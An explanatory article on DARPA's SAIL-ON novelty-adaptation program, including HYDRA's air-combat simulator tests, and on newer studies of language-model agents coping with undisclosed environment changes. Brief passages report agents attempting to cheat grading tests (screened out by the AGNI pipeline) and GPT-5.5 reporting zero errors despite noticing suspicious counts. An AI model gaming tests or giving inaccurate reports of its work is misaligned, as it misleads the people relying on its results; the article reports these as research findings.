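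HYDRA got through the second battle by luck and lost an aircraft in the third. It then raised the missile range in its model from two cells to four. Its new plan went around the danger area and took 41 steps instead of 33. A difference of three wins in 19 battles could easily be chance, but the change of route is better evidence that the repair worked.

The test was also easy for HYDRA. The researchers changed only missile range, which was the only number HYDRA could repair, so it had no other explanation to consider.

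### More kinds of change

For the 2024 version, the researchers introduced six of the eight types of novelty, leaving out actions and interactions. They ran campaigns of 20 battles, introducing the novelty at a random point and drawing its strength from a normal distribution. They used SOLVE with AFSIM as the high-fidelity simulator and a simpler version of AFSIM, with less accumulated randomness, as the medium-fidelity simulator.

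They published high-fidelity results for four types:

| Change | Target destroyed: baseline | Target destroyed: HYDRA | Aircraft survived: baseline | Aircraft survived: HYDRA | HYDRA's false alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A protected building near the target | 0% | 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Longer missile range | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% | 22% |
| A target that survives more hits | 0% | 64% | 100% | 93% | 17% |
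| Severe weather | 0% | 71% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with a single campaign for each change. For example, those for the longer missile range correspond to nine normal battles and 11 changed ones, with HYDRA destroying the target in only one of the 11. That is far below its 95% success rate in the 2023 test, but the baseline's rate also fell, from 79% to zero, so the later test was evidently much harder.

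HYDRA did better with the tougher target and the weather. It appears to have destroyed the target in nine of 14 battles with the tougher target and 12 of 17 with the weather. Some of the remaining failures may have been unavoidable, because an enemy unit could require more missiles than the aircraft carried.

In the battles with the protected building, HYDRA should destroy a low share of targets. It learns about the building only by hitting it, when a news report after the battle says that it hit something it should have spared. It then infers which target the building must be near and aborts later missions, a response the researchers had built in. HYDRA hit the building in 5% of the changed battles, while the baseline hit it in all of them. Each abort would earn half a point under Chadwick and colleagues' scoring.

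HYDRA's false alarms apparently came from treating every failed mission as a novelty, though missions in this simulator can fail by chance. In normal battles before the range change, HYDRA destroyed the target 78% of the time and raised false alarms 22% of the time. Before the target became tougher, the figures were 83% and 17%. The baseline won all its normal battles.

The baseline is also unclear. Chao and colleagues describe it in one place as HYDRA without novelty handling and in another as the simulators' built-in planner. If it was the built-in planner, the comparison reflects other differences between HYDRA and that planner as well as the effect of novelty handling.

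In the medium-fidelity simulator, HYDRA detected all six changes and raised no false alarms. This table shows its first successful repair for each change except weather, which took three repairs. The published results have no baseline.

| Change | HYDRA's repair | Time to repair | Target destroyed | Aircraft survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected building | Building near the target | 31 seconds | 5% | 100% |
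| Longer missile range | Missile range up by one cell | 74 seconds | 100% | 50% |
| Tougher target | Target survives one more hit | 7 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| Severe weather | Weather zone at a new location | 51 seconds | 85% | 100% |
| New goal for the enemy | Missile range up by one cell | 31 seconds | 100% | 50% |
| New event | Missile range up by one cell | 31 seconds | 100% | 50% |

Chao and colleagues illustrate the last two types with an enemy aircraft that patrols a different area and the arrival of an advanced enemy fighter. HYDRA attributed both changes to the ground launcher. Its new route avoided the enemy aircraft only because they were operating near the area it now treated as dangerous. If they had patrolled elsewhere, the same repair could have lengthened the route without making it safer.

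Even when the missile range really was the cause, adding one cell was not enough, because the aircraft still sometimes flew within reach of the launcher. In about half of those encounters both aircraft escaped, and in the rest one was shot down while the other destroyed the target. HYDRA could not repair its model further because its planning language cannot represent chance outcomes, such as a 50% chance of escape.

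As in the 2023 test, the changes matched the numbers that HYDRA could adjust, except for the two involving enemy aircraft. HYDRA had no information about a change when a campaign began. But the researchers who prepared it for the domain also ran the tests, so the results are weaker evidence than those from the program's blind trials.

### The final evaluation

The slides in *Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues, 2022) include a map labeled "Capstone Scenario". It shows high-risk and low-risk areas for the friendly side, based on the range that side believes the enemy's missiles have, with a separate line for their actual range. If the friendly side underestimated the range, a dangerous route would look safe.

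Scores from the final evaluation do not appear to be public. Holder and colleagues report no results from the military domain and only refer readers to the papers by Chadwick's and Chao's groups. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page lists the program as complete but gives no results. A synopsis from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, mentions only the plan to evaluate the systems in a military domain. Chao and colleagues do not present their tests as the final evaluation, and the tests cover only one of the program's ten agent teams. How the other agents would have compared with HYDRA in this domain is unknown.

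The researchers posted a revised version of the HYDRA paper in February 2025. They planned to let HYDRA make more complex changes to its model and adapt during a mission.

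## What the program concluded

In their 2025 retrospective, Holder and colleagues drew five lessons from SAIL-ON's three major evaluations. All four authors, including Senator and Loyall, had worked on the program. Their lessons are:

1. Agents can perform well after a novelty through resilience as well as adaptation, so their performance does not depend directly on detection.
2. Characterizing a novelty did little to help agents adapt to it.
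3. Acting in a world and recognizing what is in it are fundamentally different problems.
4. Hiding the test novelties makes results hard for reviewers to verify, but it is essential for building open-world agents.
5. There is no clear way to measure the difficulty of a task in advance.

Holder and colleagues considered a complete review of the results beyond the scope of their article, so they give no table of scores by agent, domain or type of novelty. Readers cannot tell from the article how many agents did well without adapting, or how much difference characterization made. The special issue that the article introduces has papers from only three of the ten agent teams and one of the six evaluation teams, but results published elsewhere allow a partial check of the program's conclusions.

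### How an agent can cope with a change it never notices

In 2021, Muhammad and colleagues wrote that agents must detect and characterize novelties to accommodate them. Holder and colleagues found that some agents kept performing well without adapting, because their methods did not depend on the details that had changed.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* reports that its Monopoly planner copes with variations of the game partly because its formula relies on attributes such as current rents and has few fixed constants. For example, if an agent calculates a property's value from the current rents each turn and the rent on a cheap property triples, the agent will value that property more highly without comparing the new rent with the old one. An agent that had learned never to buy the property would first have to discover that its rule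 was out of date.

Varied training can have a similar effect. Balloch and colleagues note that moving the goal may not hurt the performance of an agent that trained on randomly arranged grids. An agent's surroundings can also let it handle a novelty without understanding it. Goel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has no concept of a ferry and finds a bridge closed. If a detour leads straight onto the ferry, the car can cross the river just by following the road, but if there is only a sign suggesting the ferry, the car has to work out what a ferry is.

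The Monopoly results fit this lesson. The planner won 82% of games on one group of novelties while detecting only 32% of them. Across all nine groups, the correlation between detection rate and win rate was about 0.17 for the planner and 0.47 for the best competitor. Nine groups are too few to distinguish either figure from zero. The comparison is also rough because some novelties do more damage than others even when an agent detects them.

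Detecting a novelty does not guarantee that an agent will recover from it. In *NovPhy*, the hand-written Angry Birds player Datalab correctly detected upward gravity in 44% of trials, after about five levels on average, but it passed none of the last 20 levels.

But resilience helps only while the old approach still works. When a cart became ten times heavier, HYDRA recovered by repairing its model, while the same planner without repair did not. Thai and colleagues' Monopoly agent also won more games with its novelty handling switched on. The evidence therefore supports the claim that performance does not depend "directly" on detection, but not the stronger claim that detection is unnecessary.

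Holder and colleagues conclude that agents must divide their resources between detecting novelty and accommodating it, and balance looking for novelty against making use of it. Goel and colleagues' agent prioritizes its task and explores mainly when it cannot finish the task or when the signs of novelty are very strong. It therefore avoids investigating every new arrangement of trees, but it could miss a less obvious helpful change.

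### Why characterization helped so little

Holder and colleagues do not describe the comparison behind their finding on characterization. The form that characterization took may explain the finding. In the final phase, agents had to classify novelties by the novelty hierarchy, but an agent cannot tell from a label such as "relation" what to do differently. HYDRA's correction to the cart's mass was more useful because it both described the change and improved the agent's plans.

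An agent can also succeed when its explanation of a novelty is wrong or when it has none. HYDRA attributed losses to a ground launcher when enemy aircraft had caused them, but its new route happened to avoid both. Musliner and colleagues found that general tactics, such as removing obstacles, worked without an explanation.

Scheirer, who co-edited the program's book on theories of novelty, thinks agents need characterization to tell harmless novelties from those they must deal with. The disagreement may come down to how serious a mistake would be. An agent with 100 games of Polycraft can try something and see whether it works, but a pilotless jet may not get a second attempt.

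Published experiments do not settle the question. When developers switched off novelty handling in their Monopoly agents, they removed detection, characterization and accommodation together. A direct test would remove only characterization.

Characterizing novelty can also help people. Holder and colleagues still want future systems to explain why a situation is novel, particularly in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where people need to understand an AI system's decisions.

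### Acting and recognizing

In the smart-home tests, feedback depended on reporting a novelty, so detection mattered more than in Monopoly. This difference supports the distinction between agents that act and agents that recognize. The finding that agents can perform well without detecting novelty therefore applies mainly to those that act.

A single approach to both kinds of task would need a way of representing data that works in every domain, and Scheirer says none exists. One proposal is to convert all data into a single format, such as a spectrogram, which shows how the frequencies in a signal change over time. Scheirer expects designers to reduce, but not eliminate, an agent's dependence on its domain.

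Some systems already do both kinds of task. Scheirer's examples are mobile robots and programs that learn video games from the images on the screen. This suggests that the important difference is whether a system can get information by acting, since both kinds of system may have to interpret the same images.

### Hidden tests and unpredictable difficulty

Results from the early version of Coltrane, which Loyall and colleagues presented in 2022, suggest why hidden novelties matter. In Polycraft, it detected all eight novelties its developers had designed, but only 64% of those in a blind test. If the two sets had been equally easy to detect, the chance of detecting all eight would have been about $0.64^8$, or 3%. Such a gap can arise even when developers are honest, because the changes they think of when testing an agent are likely to resemble those they thought of when building it.

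Scheirer warns that any leaked information shrinks the range of changes a detector has to consider. He recommends practice novelties that do not appear in the final test, a clear statement of everything the agent is supposed to know, and a range of possible novelties too large to program by hand. The statement would also help reviewers, since evaluators can publish it without revealing the test.

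In Monopoly, too, the evaluators' difficulty grades did not reliably predict performance. The planner's win rates fell steadily from easy to medium to hard novelties in only one of the three categories, and the best competitor's did so in none. Doctor and colleagues had hoped that measures of domain complexity could eventually predict difficulty. Pinto, Xue and colleagues calculated difficulty in advance for Angry Birds, but only the difficulty of detecting a narrow class of changes.

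### Improving through disruption

SAIL-ON mostly tested whether an agent could recover from a change. Kejriwal and Kildebeck, who had both worked on the program's evaluations, proposed a more demanding goal with colleagues in the 2024 paper *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*. They distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning, and argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, not merely robust.

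Their example is the immune system, which withstands infections and also becomes better at fighting them. They apply the same idea to AI because environmental changes can cause anything from catastrophic failure to behavior that ignores the new context, and a system that only withstands one change is no better prepared for the next.

The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) separates antifragility from three other responses to disruption. Examples from SAIL-ON's domains illustrate them:

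| Response | Effect of disruption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile | The system loses performance | A ViZDoom baseline loses every game when each turn rotates the player too far |
| Robust | The system carries on unchanged | A pole balancer copes with moderately stronger gravity |
| Resilient | The system adapts and returns to its earlier performance | HYDRA learns to balance a pole on a heavier cart |
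| Antifragile | The system gains from disruption | An agent handles each new kind of novelty better than the last |

Holder and colleagues use "resilient" for agents that cope without adapting, which the white paper would call robust.

The white paper also quotes a stricter definition from Nassim Taleb, who introduced the term. An antifragile system has a convex response to disruption, at least within some range. If $f(x)$ is the benefit from a disruption of size $x$, convexity means that for two different sizes $a$ and $b$

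$$\frac{f(a)+f(b)}{2} > f\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)$$

For example, if $f(x)=x^2$, disruptions of sizes 1 and 3 bring an average benefit of 5, while two disruptions of size 2 bring an average of 4. The system benefits from more variable disruptions even when their average size stays the same. According to the white paper, no AI model was known to meet this definition in 2021.

SAIL-ON's trials could not measure improvement from one novelty to the next, because the evaluators reset the agents after every trial. A higher score after a novelty would not show that an agent had improved, since the novelty might have made the task easier. A better test would give the same new change to two copies of an agent, one fresh and one that had kept what it learned from ten earlier changes. Characterization might also be more valuable in such a test, because an agent that knew what had changed before could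 recognize when its old solution applied again.

One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a system abruptly loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Holder and colleagues call for better ways to prevent it. Another obstacle is that a system must experience disruption to benefit from it. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety, recommends learning from small, manageable failures and near-failures to prepare for rare disasters, though it accepts that robustness may be enough in stable, predictable environments. Antifragility would be hardest to achieve where even a first failure is unacceptable, such as when an aircraft could be lost.

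### Single, sudden and lasting changes

Langley originally described the problem as one of sudden, long-term changes. SAIL-ON's trials followed that pattern, and each trial had at most one change. Real changes can be gradual or temporary, and several can happen together.

*Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022) gives the example of a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest, which might get a spider's web tangled in a rotor, meet a strong updraft or fog, or have its camera short-circuit in the humidity. A SAIL-ON trial would introduce one such problem and keep it for every remaining flight. In the forest, fog could arrive while the camera was failing, and the fog could then clear. The drone would have to tell the effects of the two problems apart and notice when normal conditions returned. SAIL-ON did not test either ability.

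Langley replies to a broader version of this objection, writing that the phrase "open-world learning" has led some researchers to think the problem must be entirely unconstrained, which he considers unrealistic. Changes are piecemeal, so most of an agent's old knowledge remains useful and helps it learn from limited experience. Holder and colleagues treat gradual change as a separate problem, which continual learning usually addresses.

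These replies justify testing agents on changes that leave most of the world intact, but they don't justify limiting each test to one change. That limit favors agents such as HYDRA, whose focused search assumes a single cause.

Langley also argues that a complete theory should cover changes to an agent's own motives. If a damaged rotor prevents the drone from achieving some of its objectives, the drone may have to value other activities, much as an injured runner might take up golf or coaching. SAIL-ON deliberately did not change the tested agent's own goals.

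### Simulated worlds

DARPA required agents to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor them to one game. But every interactive domain, including the military one, was a simulation, and success in simulation may not carry over to physical machines. The underwater vehicle, for example, replanned constantly once it was at sea.

Simulations do have advantages. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) notes that large sandbox games have clear rules and immediate consequences, and that researchers can compare agents with people in them. Researchers can also cut off an agent's feedback. If the agent still performs well after a change without it, its success probably comes from earlier training rather than adaptation. SAIL-ON's reaction measures often failed to distinguish the two.

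The same paper warns that an open-world test can become a fixed target once its tasks, scoring and training data stop changing. SAIL-ON's hidden novelties delayed this, but developers can now practice on the ones evaluators have released.

### Changes that evaluators had imagined

An evaluator can program only changes that a person or software has proposed. In *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, Xu (2024) distinguishes partially open worlds from fully open ones. He argues that evaluating intelligence requires a fully open world, and that a partially open one can shift attention to skills for particular problems. But he considers partially open worlds useful if researchers carefully examine the assumptions behind their systems.

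The program's participants largely concede that it is hard to test agents on true novelty. Holder and colleagues write that true open-world tasks are ones nobody has considered yet, even in simulation. Kejriwal, in *Explore open-world learning at the edge*, calls evaluation a conceptual challenge because the situations must be genuinely unexpected. Cohen's article about Kejriwal's work, *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers might anticipate a squirrel on the road but not a chicken in a city. Once testers think of the chicken, it is no longer unexpected to them.

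A change that the evaluators have thought of can still be unexpected to the car and its developers, and the firewall was meant to preserve that surprise. But a firewall cannot help with changes that neither the evaluators nor the agent builders have thought of, and both groups worked from the same eight types of novelty.

Agents have a similar limit. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that designers must anticipate novelties to some extent, because an agent needs an initial set of categories for describing the world. Their agent cannot extend the way it represents the world, so it cannot capture a novelty that its representation can't express.

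## Language-model agents facing undisclosed changes

Most SAIL-ON agents could describe a change only in terms their designers had supplied, such as HYDRA's list of adjustable numbers. A language-model agent, in which a large language model makes the decisions, is less limited in this way. It has been trained on a vast amount of text and can describe almost any change in ordinary language. If a door appears in its path, it can draw on information from its training about what doors are and how they open.

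A language-model agent usually has no written model of the world that a program could compare with events and repair. Its assumptions are spread across billions of parameters, which normally stay fixed while it works. During a task, it can adapt only through its input text, which includes its instructions, its earlier reasoning and the results of its actions. The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that such agents explore by varying their choices at random, without using the results to improve a predictive model.

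In September 2026, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Microsoft published *When Successful Strategies Fail*, the most direct test so far of how these agents handle undisclosed changes. They studied terminal agents, which type commands into a computer's text interface. The paper defines novelty much as DARPA did, as a change that breaks an assumption behind a successful run while the goal stays the same.

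### How the pipeline breaks an assumption

There are many ways to complete a terminal task, so an arbitrary change may make no difference, or may make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a pipeline that starts from runs that worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 plays every role in it. In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background and then train and register a small statistical model. AGNI changed this task as follows:

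1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 compares the attempts with a reference solution and lists what they took for granted. Here, they started the server with "nohup", a standard command that keeps a program running after the user logs out.
3. GPT-5.5 proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions. AGNI drops proposals that look impractical or unlikely to affect behavior.
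4. GPT-5.5 builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution. In this case, it adds a fake "nohup" that refuses to launch the server. Starting the server directly still works, and the instructions and grading tests stay the same.
5. AGNI runs both reference solutions. The new one must pass, and the original must fail.
6. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times, with no information about the change. At least one attempt must succeed.
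7. GPT-5.5 reads these attempts step by step. AGNI rejects the change if a successful attempt shows no adaptation, or if any attempt tries to cheat the tests.

The changes can affect what the agent observes, which tools it can use, what it may do, or how the environment responds. Unlike the novelty hierarchy, this scheme has no category for changes in other agents.

Singh and colleagues made 140 test pairs from the Endless Terminals collection, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 rated how plausibly each change could occur in practice, and 72% of the changes scored at least four out of five.

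### The adaptation gap

Let $P_{\text{base}}$ be an agent's success rate on the original tasks and $P_{\text{novel}}$ its success rate on the changed ones. The adaptation gap is the difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}$$

Each of seven models made five attempts at every task, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

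| Model | Endless Terminals: original | Changed | TB-Lite: original | Changed | Terminal-Bench 2: original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 93.2 | 71.7 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 83.6 | 58.3 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 49.3 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 52.7 | 17.6 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
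| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 10.3 | 21.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 63.6 | 37.6 | 56.2 | 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets. GPT-5.5 lost only about nine points on Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the lowest average score on the original tasks. But the pipeline favored GPT-5.5, because it kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once in both versions.

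A model's score on the original tasks did not reliably predict how much it would drop on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but scored more than 12 points below both on the changed tasks, where those two matched GPT-5.5.

More reasoning before each action helped some models. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort, and its gap shrank from 44.0 points to 32.6. Kimi-2.6 did best on changed tasks at medium effort.

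These gaps do not measure how much performance an agent would lose in everyday use. AGNI kept a pair only if the original reference solution failed in the changed environment, which excluded the many harmless changes. It also discarded changes that GPT-5.5 handled without adapting, so its results leave out much of the resilience that SAIL-ON's evaluators had observed. If one software update in 20 broke an agent's approach and the rest had no effect, an agent with a 30-point gap would lose an average of 1.5 points.

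The selection made the changes relevant to models other than GPT-5.5. Depending on the model and set, 90.7% to 99.0% of attempts at changed tasks used the altered component, and few successful attempts avoided it.

### What disclosure recovered

In a third condition, the instructions stated exactly what had changed but not how to deal with it. If $P_{\text{disc}}$ is the success rate in this condition, the disclosure gain and the recovered share of the gap are

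$$\Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}} \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}$$

For example, if an agent succeeds on 90% of original tasks, 60% of changed tasks, and 81% of changed tasks when the change is disclosed, disclosing the change recovers 21 of the 30 points lost, or 70%.

On Endless Terminals, disclosing the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed. In SAIL-ON's terms, an informed agent doesn't have to detect or characterize the change, only accommodate it. Some of the gain may come from saved turns, because an informed agent can plan around the change from its first command and doesn't spend any of its 32 turns on an approach that can't work.

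### Between seeing a change and responding to it

Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label each step of the agents' attempts at changed Endless Terminals tasks. An agent "observes" a change when evidence of the change appears on the screen, and "recognizes" it when the agent treats that evidence as unexpected. The agent "diagnoses" the change when it identifies the cause well enough to act, and "revises" its strategy when it gets past the obstacle with a new method.

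GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Singh and colleagues conclude that agents often see the evidence but fail to diagnose the change and revise their strategy. This describes Grok-4.20 well, but GPT-5.5 nearly always revised its strategy once it had recognized the change, so most of its failures probably came from the roughly 20% of attempts in which it noticed nothing unusual.

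Some changes produce no error message unless the agent tests its work. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to build a login service, and an altered setting made the service crash at startup. In one attempt, the agent confirmed that the finished file existed and stopped without running it. In another, it launched the service, read the error and fixed the problem.

An agent can also notice evidence of a change and dismiss it. In one task, agents had to count error messages in log files, but AGNI had changed the files' text encoding, so ordinary searches found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts were suspicious, but it repeated its searches and reported that there were no error messages. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and counted correctly.

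The next table compares the models' behavior on the changed tasks. The last two columns show how often an attempt succeeded after the agent revised its strategy, with and without a diagnosis.

| Model | Repeated a failed approach | Stopped right after a failed or partial step | Success, with diagnosis | Success, without diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 14% | 96% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 20% | 86% | 59% |
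| Kimi-2.6 | 18% | 11% | 87% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17% | 12% | 86% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 21% | 64% | 22% |
| Grok-4.20 | 41% | 16% | 64% | 20% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 28% | 31% | 57% | 16% |

Every model did better when it diagnosed the problem before changing its approach. Diagnosis here means identifying a specific cause, such as a changed text encoding, rather than a type from the novelty hierarchy, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with SAIL-ON's finding on characterization. The correlation doesn't show that diagnosis caused the improvement, since changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix.

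### Training agents on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 Endless Terminals tasks or on mixtures of original and changed ones. Most runs used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, but one used ECHO, which also trains the model to predict the terminal's output. The last column of the table shows the gap as a share of the original success rate.

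| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 80% |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 80% |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% | 62% |
| GRPO, original tasks plus changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 51% |
| GRPO, both versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 51% |
| The same, with a label for the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 41% |

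Ordinary GRPO training raised the model's success rate, which widened the gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the share of success lost stayed the same. ECHO reduced that share without using any changed tasks. Learning to predict results may help an agent cope when they differ from what it expected, though one comparison is weak evidence.

Training on changed tasks helped more, and requiring the model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying helped further. Extra rewards for using these labels in sensible patterns added little. With one such reward, for trying new fixes after a diagnosis, the model followed 88% of its failures with a "diagnose" or "revise" label, up from 32%, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward depended only on labels and commands, so a wrong diagnosis could receive the same reward as a right one.

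The same pipeline produced the training and test changes, so the model may have partly learned what AGNI's changes are like. On TB-Lite, whose tasks came from a different source, training on both versions raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 24.6% to 35.5% on Endless Terminals with the same method.

### Changed and failing tools

Many language-model agents use tools, programs they call to look something up or carry out an action. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the small model Qwen2.5-7B to use a set of tools, one by imitating correct examples and one by reinforcement learning. Both achieved nearly perfect scores when nothing changed.

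The researchers then replaced tool names with random codes, changed how the tools calculated their results, or reversed the order in which the agent had to use them. Both versions of the agent did worse. The imitation-trained agent kept using familiar names and sequences, while the other paid more attention to what the tools did but had trouble recognizing tasks it could not complete.

In many of these tests, the tool's description stated the new rule. For example, a tool that used to multiply by 0.5 now multiplied by 0.1, and its documentation gave the new figure. The agent had to read the description and stop applying the old rule, which is easier than discovering an undisclosed change. Other tests were closer to SAIL-ON's. In one, a tool returned an empty result with no warning, and the agent had to infer that something was wrong.

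In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on 400 tasks in which a tool could fail openly, with an error message, or silently, with a plausible but wrong answer. The failure could be brief or permanent. When no tools failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71%. The researchers repeated the tests with a general warning that tools might fail and advice on how to recover.

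| Tool failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, brief | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Open, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, brief | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

Silent failures were much more damaging because the agents accepted what the tools returned. The warning did not say which tool would fail or how, yet it multiplied success on silent failures by about four to six. The models could evidently detect many of the errors when checking for them. SAIL-ON's agents had advance notice that a change might come, so the results with a warning are more comparable to the program's. The brief failures are also not novelties in SAIL-ON's sense, because they do not persist.

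Across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary success but only five in the rate of recovery from failures. This trend is rough because the models came from several developers and differed in more than size.

### Useful discoveries that agents ignore

The planners and hybrids in the gridworld tests made little use of helpful changes. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language-model agents. They put a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, as a file or a documented command, and recorded whether the agent found it and whether it then used it.

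On Terminal-Bench, three models discovered the solution in 79% to 81% of attempts but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. The difference was greatest on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email and calendars. In 97.5% of attempts, GPT-OSS-120B saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution, but it called the command in only 0.5%.

Agents with a dedicated file editor as well as the command line solved more tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the editor triggers a learned routine of editing files without looking around first. More reasoning made agents more likely to use the solutions they found. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used 18% of the solutions it discovered at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort.

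Narrow training reduced curiosity too. A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved more of them on the first attempt than one trained on a broader set (44% against 35%), but it used the hidden solution less often. Given ten attempts per task, it also solved slightly fewer tasks.

An agent may see a file labeled as the solution and still not use it, because using it looks like cheating and developers train models not to cheat. A low rate of use therefore does not always mean that agents missed the file. An unexpected tool or shortcut without that label would better test whether agents notice opportunities.

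### Crafting worlds, Angry Birds and hybrids

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, gave a language model the explicit record that such agents normally lack. Their agent, XENON, uses the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to guess the ingredients for each item and to choose between mining, crafting and smelting. An ordinary program then corrects these guesses, using only whether each attempt succeeded:

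1. When an action has failed twice for an item without ever succeeding, the program removes it from the language model's options.
2. When it has ruled out all three actions, the program concludes that the ingredients must be wrong.
3. It replaces them with ingredients of similar items that the agent has already made, and makes all three actions available again.

If XENON has never obtained an item, it therefore needs six failures before it treats the recipe as possibly wrong. Like HYDRA's repairs, XENON's corrections change an explicit model of the world.

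Lee and colleagues altered recipes, valid actions or both in a text version of Minecraft where correctly planned actions always work. They also tested versions of the agent in which the language model corrected its own knowledge, and versions in which that knowledge went uncorrected. The table gives the share of 67 items whose requirements the agent had learned correctly after 3,000 steps.

| Recipes corrected by | Actions corrected by | Normal rules | Changed recipes | Changed actions | Both changed |
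|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Program | Language model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Language model | Program | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Nothing | Program | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The language model could correct its choice of actions under the normal rules, where its background knowledge was mostly right. When the rules contradicted that knowledge, it kept returning to what it had learned in training. Broad knowledge can therefore be a handicap when the world changes arbitrarily. But this was a small 2025 model, and a larger one might have corrected itself better. The altered rules also applied from the start, so the agent never had to notice a change partway through.

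Evidence from Angry Birds is older and less relevant. In *DeepPHY*, the best vision-language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 41% of ordinary levels, while people without special expertise passed 65%. The models sometimes hit an exposed pig but struggled to bring down structures through chain reactions. Such a model would have to play the normal game competently before it could show how well it adapts to new physics.

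A language model can also help a planner that lacks an operator. The language model proposes the missing operator, the planner uses it to build a plan, and a reinforcement learner practices the movements, guided by rewards the language model wrote. In SPOTTER's puzzle, a language model could immediately suggest moving the ball, which might avoid much of the random exploration. The agent would still have to learn the movements and test whether the suggestion was right.

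Holder and colleagues recommend research on hybrids of this kind, in which a language model reasons about a situation while other components adapt to sensor data in real time. In Hwang and Won's work with simulated devices, relying entirely on a language model's repairs raised costs, which is a reason to keep checking the model's suggestions.

### How these tests differ from SAIL-ON's trials

In a SAIL-ON trial, the change persisted, so an agent could learn from one instance to the next. Singh and colleagues' agents started each attempt afresh in an already changed environment, so they could not use one attempt to improve the next. The adaptation gap is therefore some evidence of an agent's initial reaction, but not of how well it would perform after 50 more tasks with the same change.

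Singh and colleagues also had no detection score. Their agents never had to report a change, and the researchers used GPT-5.5 to look for signs of recognition only in attempts that included a change. An agent that treated every odd result as a change would do well on this measure, whereas SAIL-ON would have counted its false alarms.

The adaptation gap, unlike SAIL-ON's reaction measures, compares each agent with itself. The disclosed condition also shows how much worse an agent did because it didn't know what had changed.

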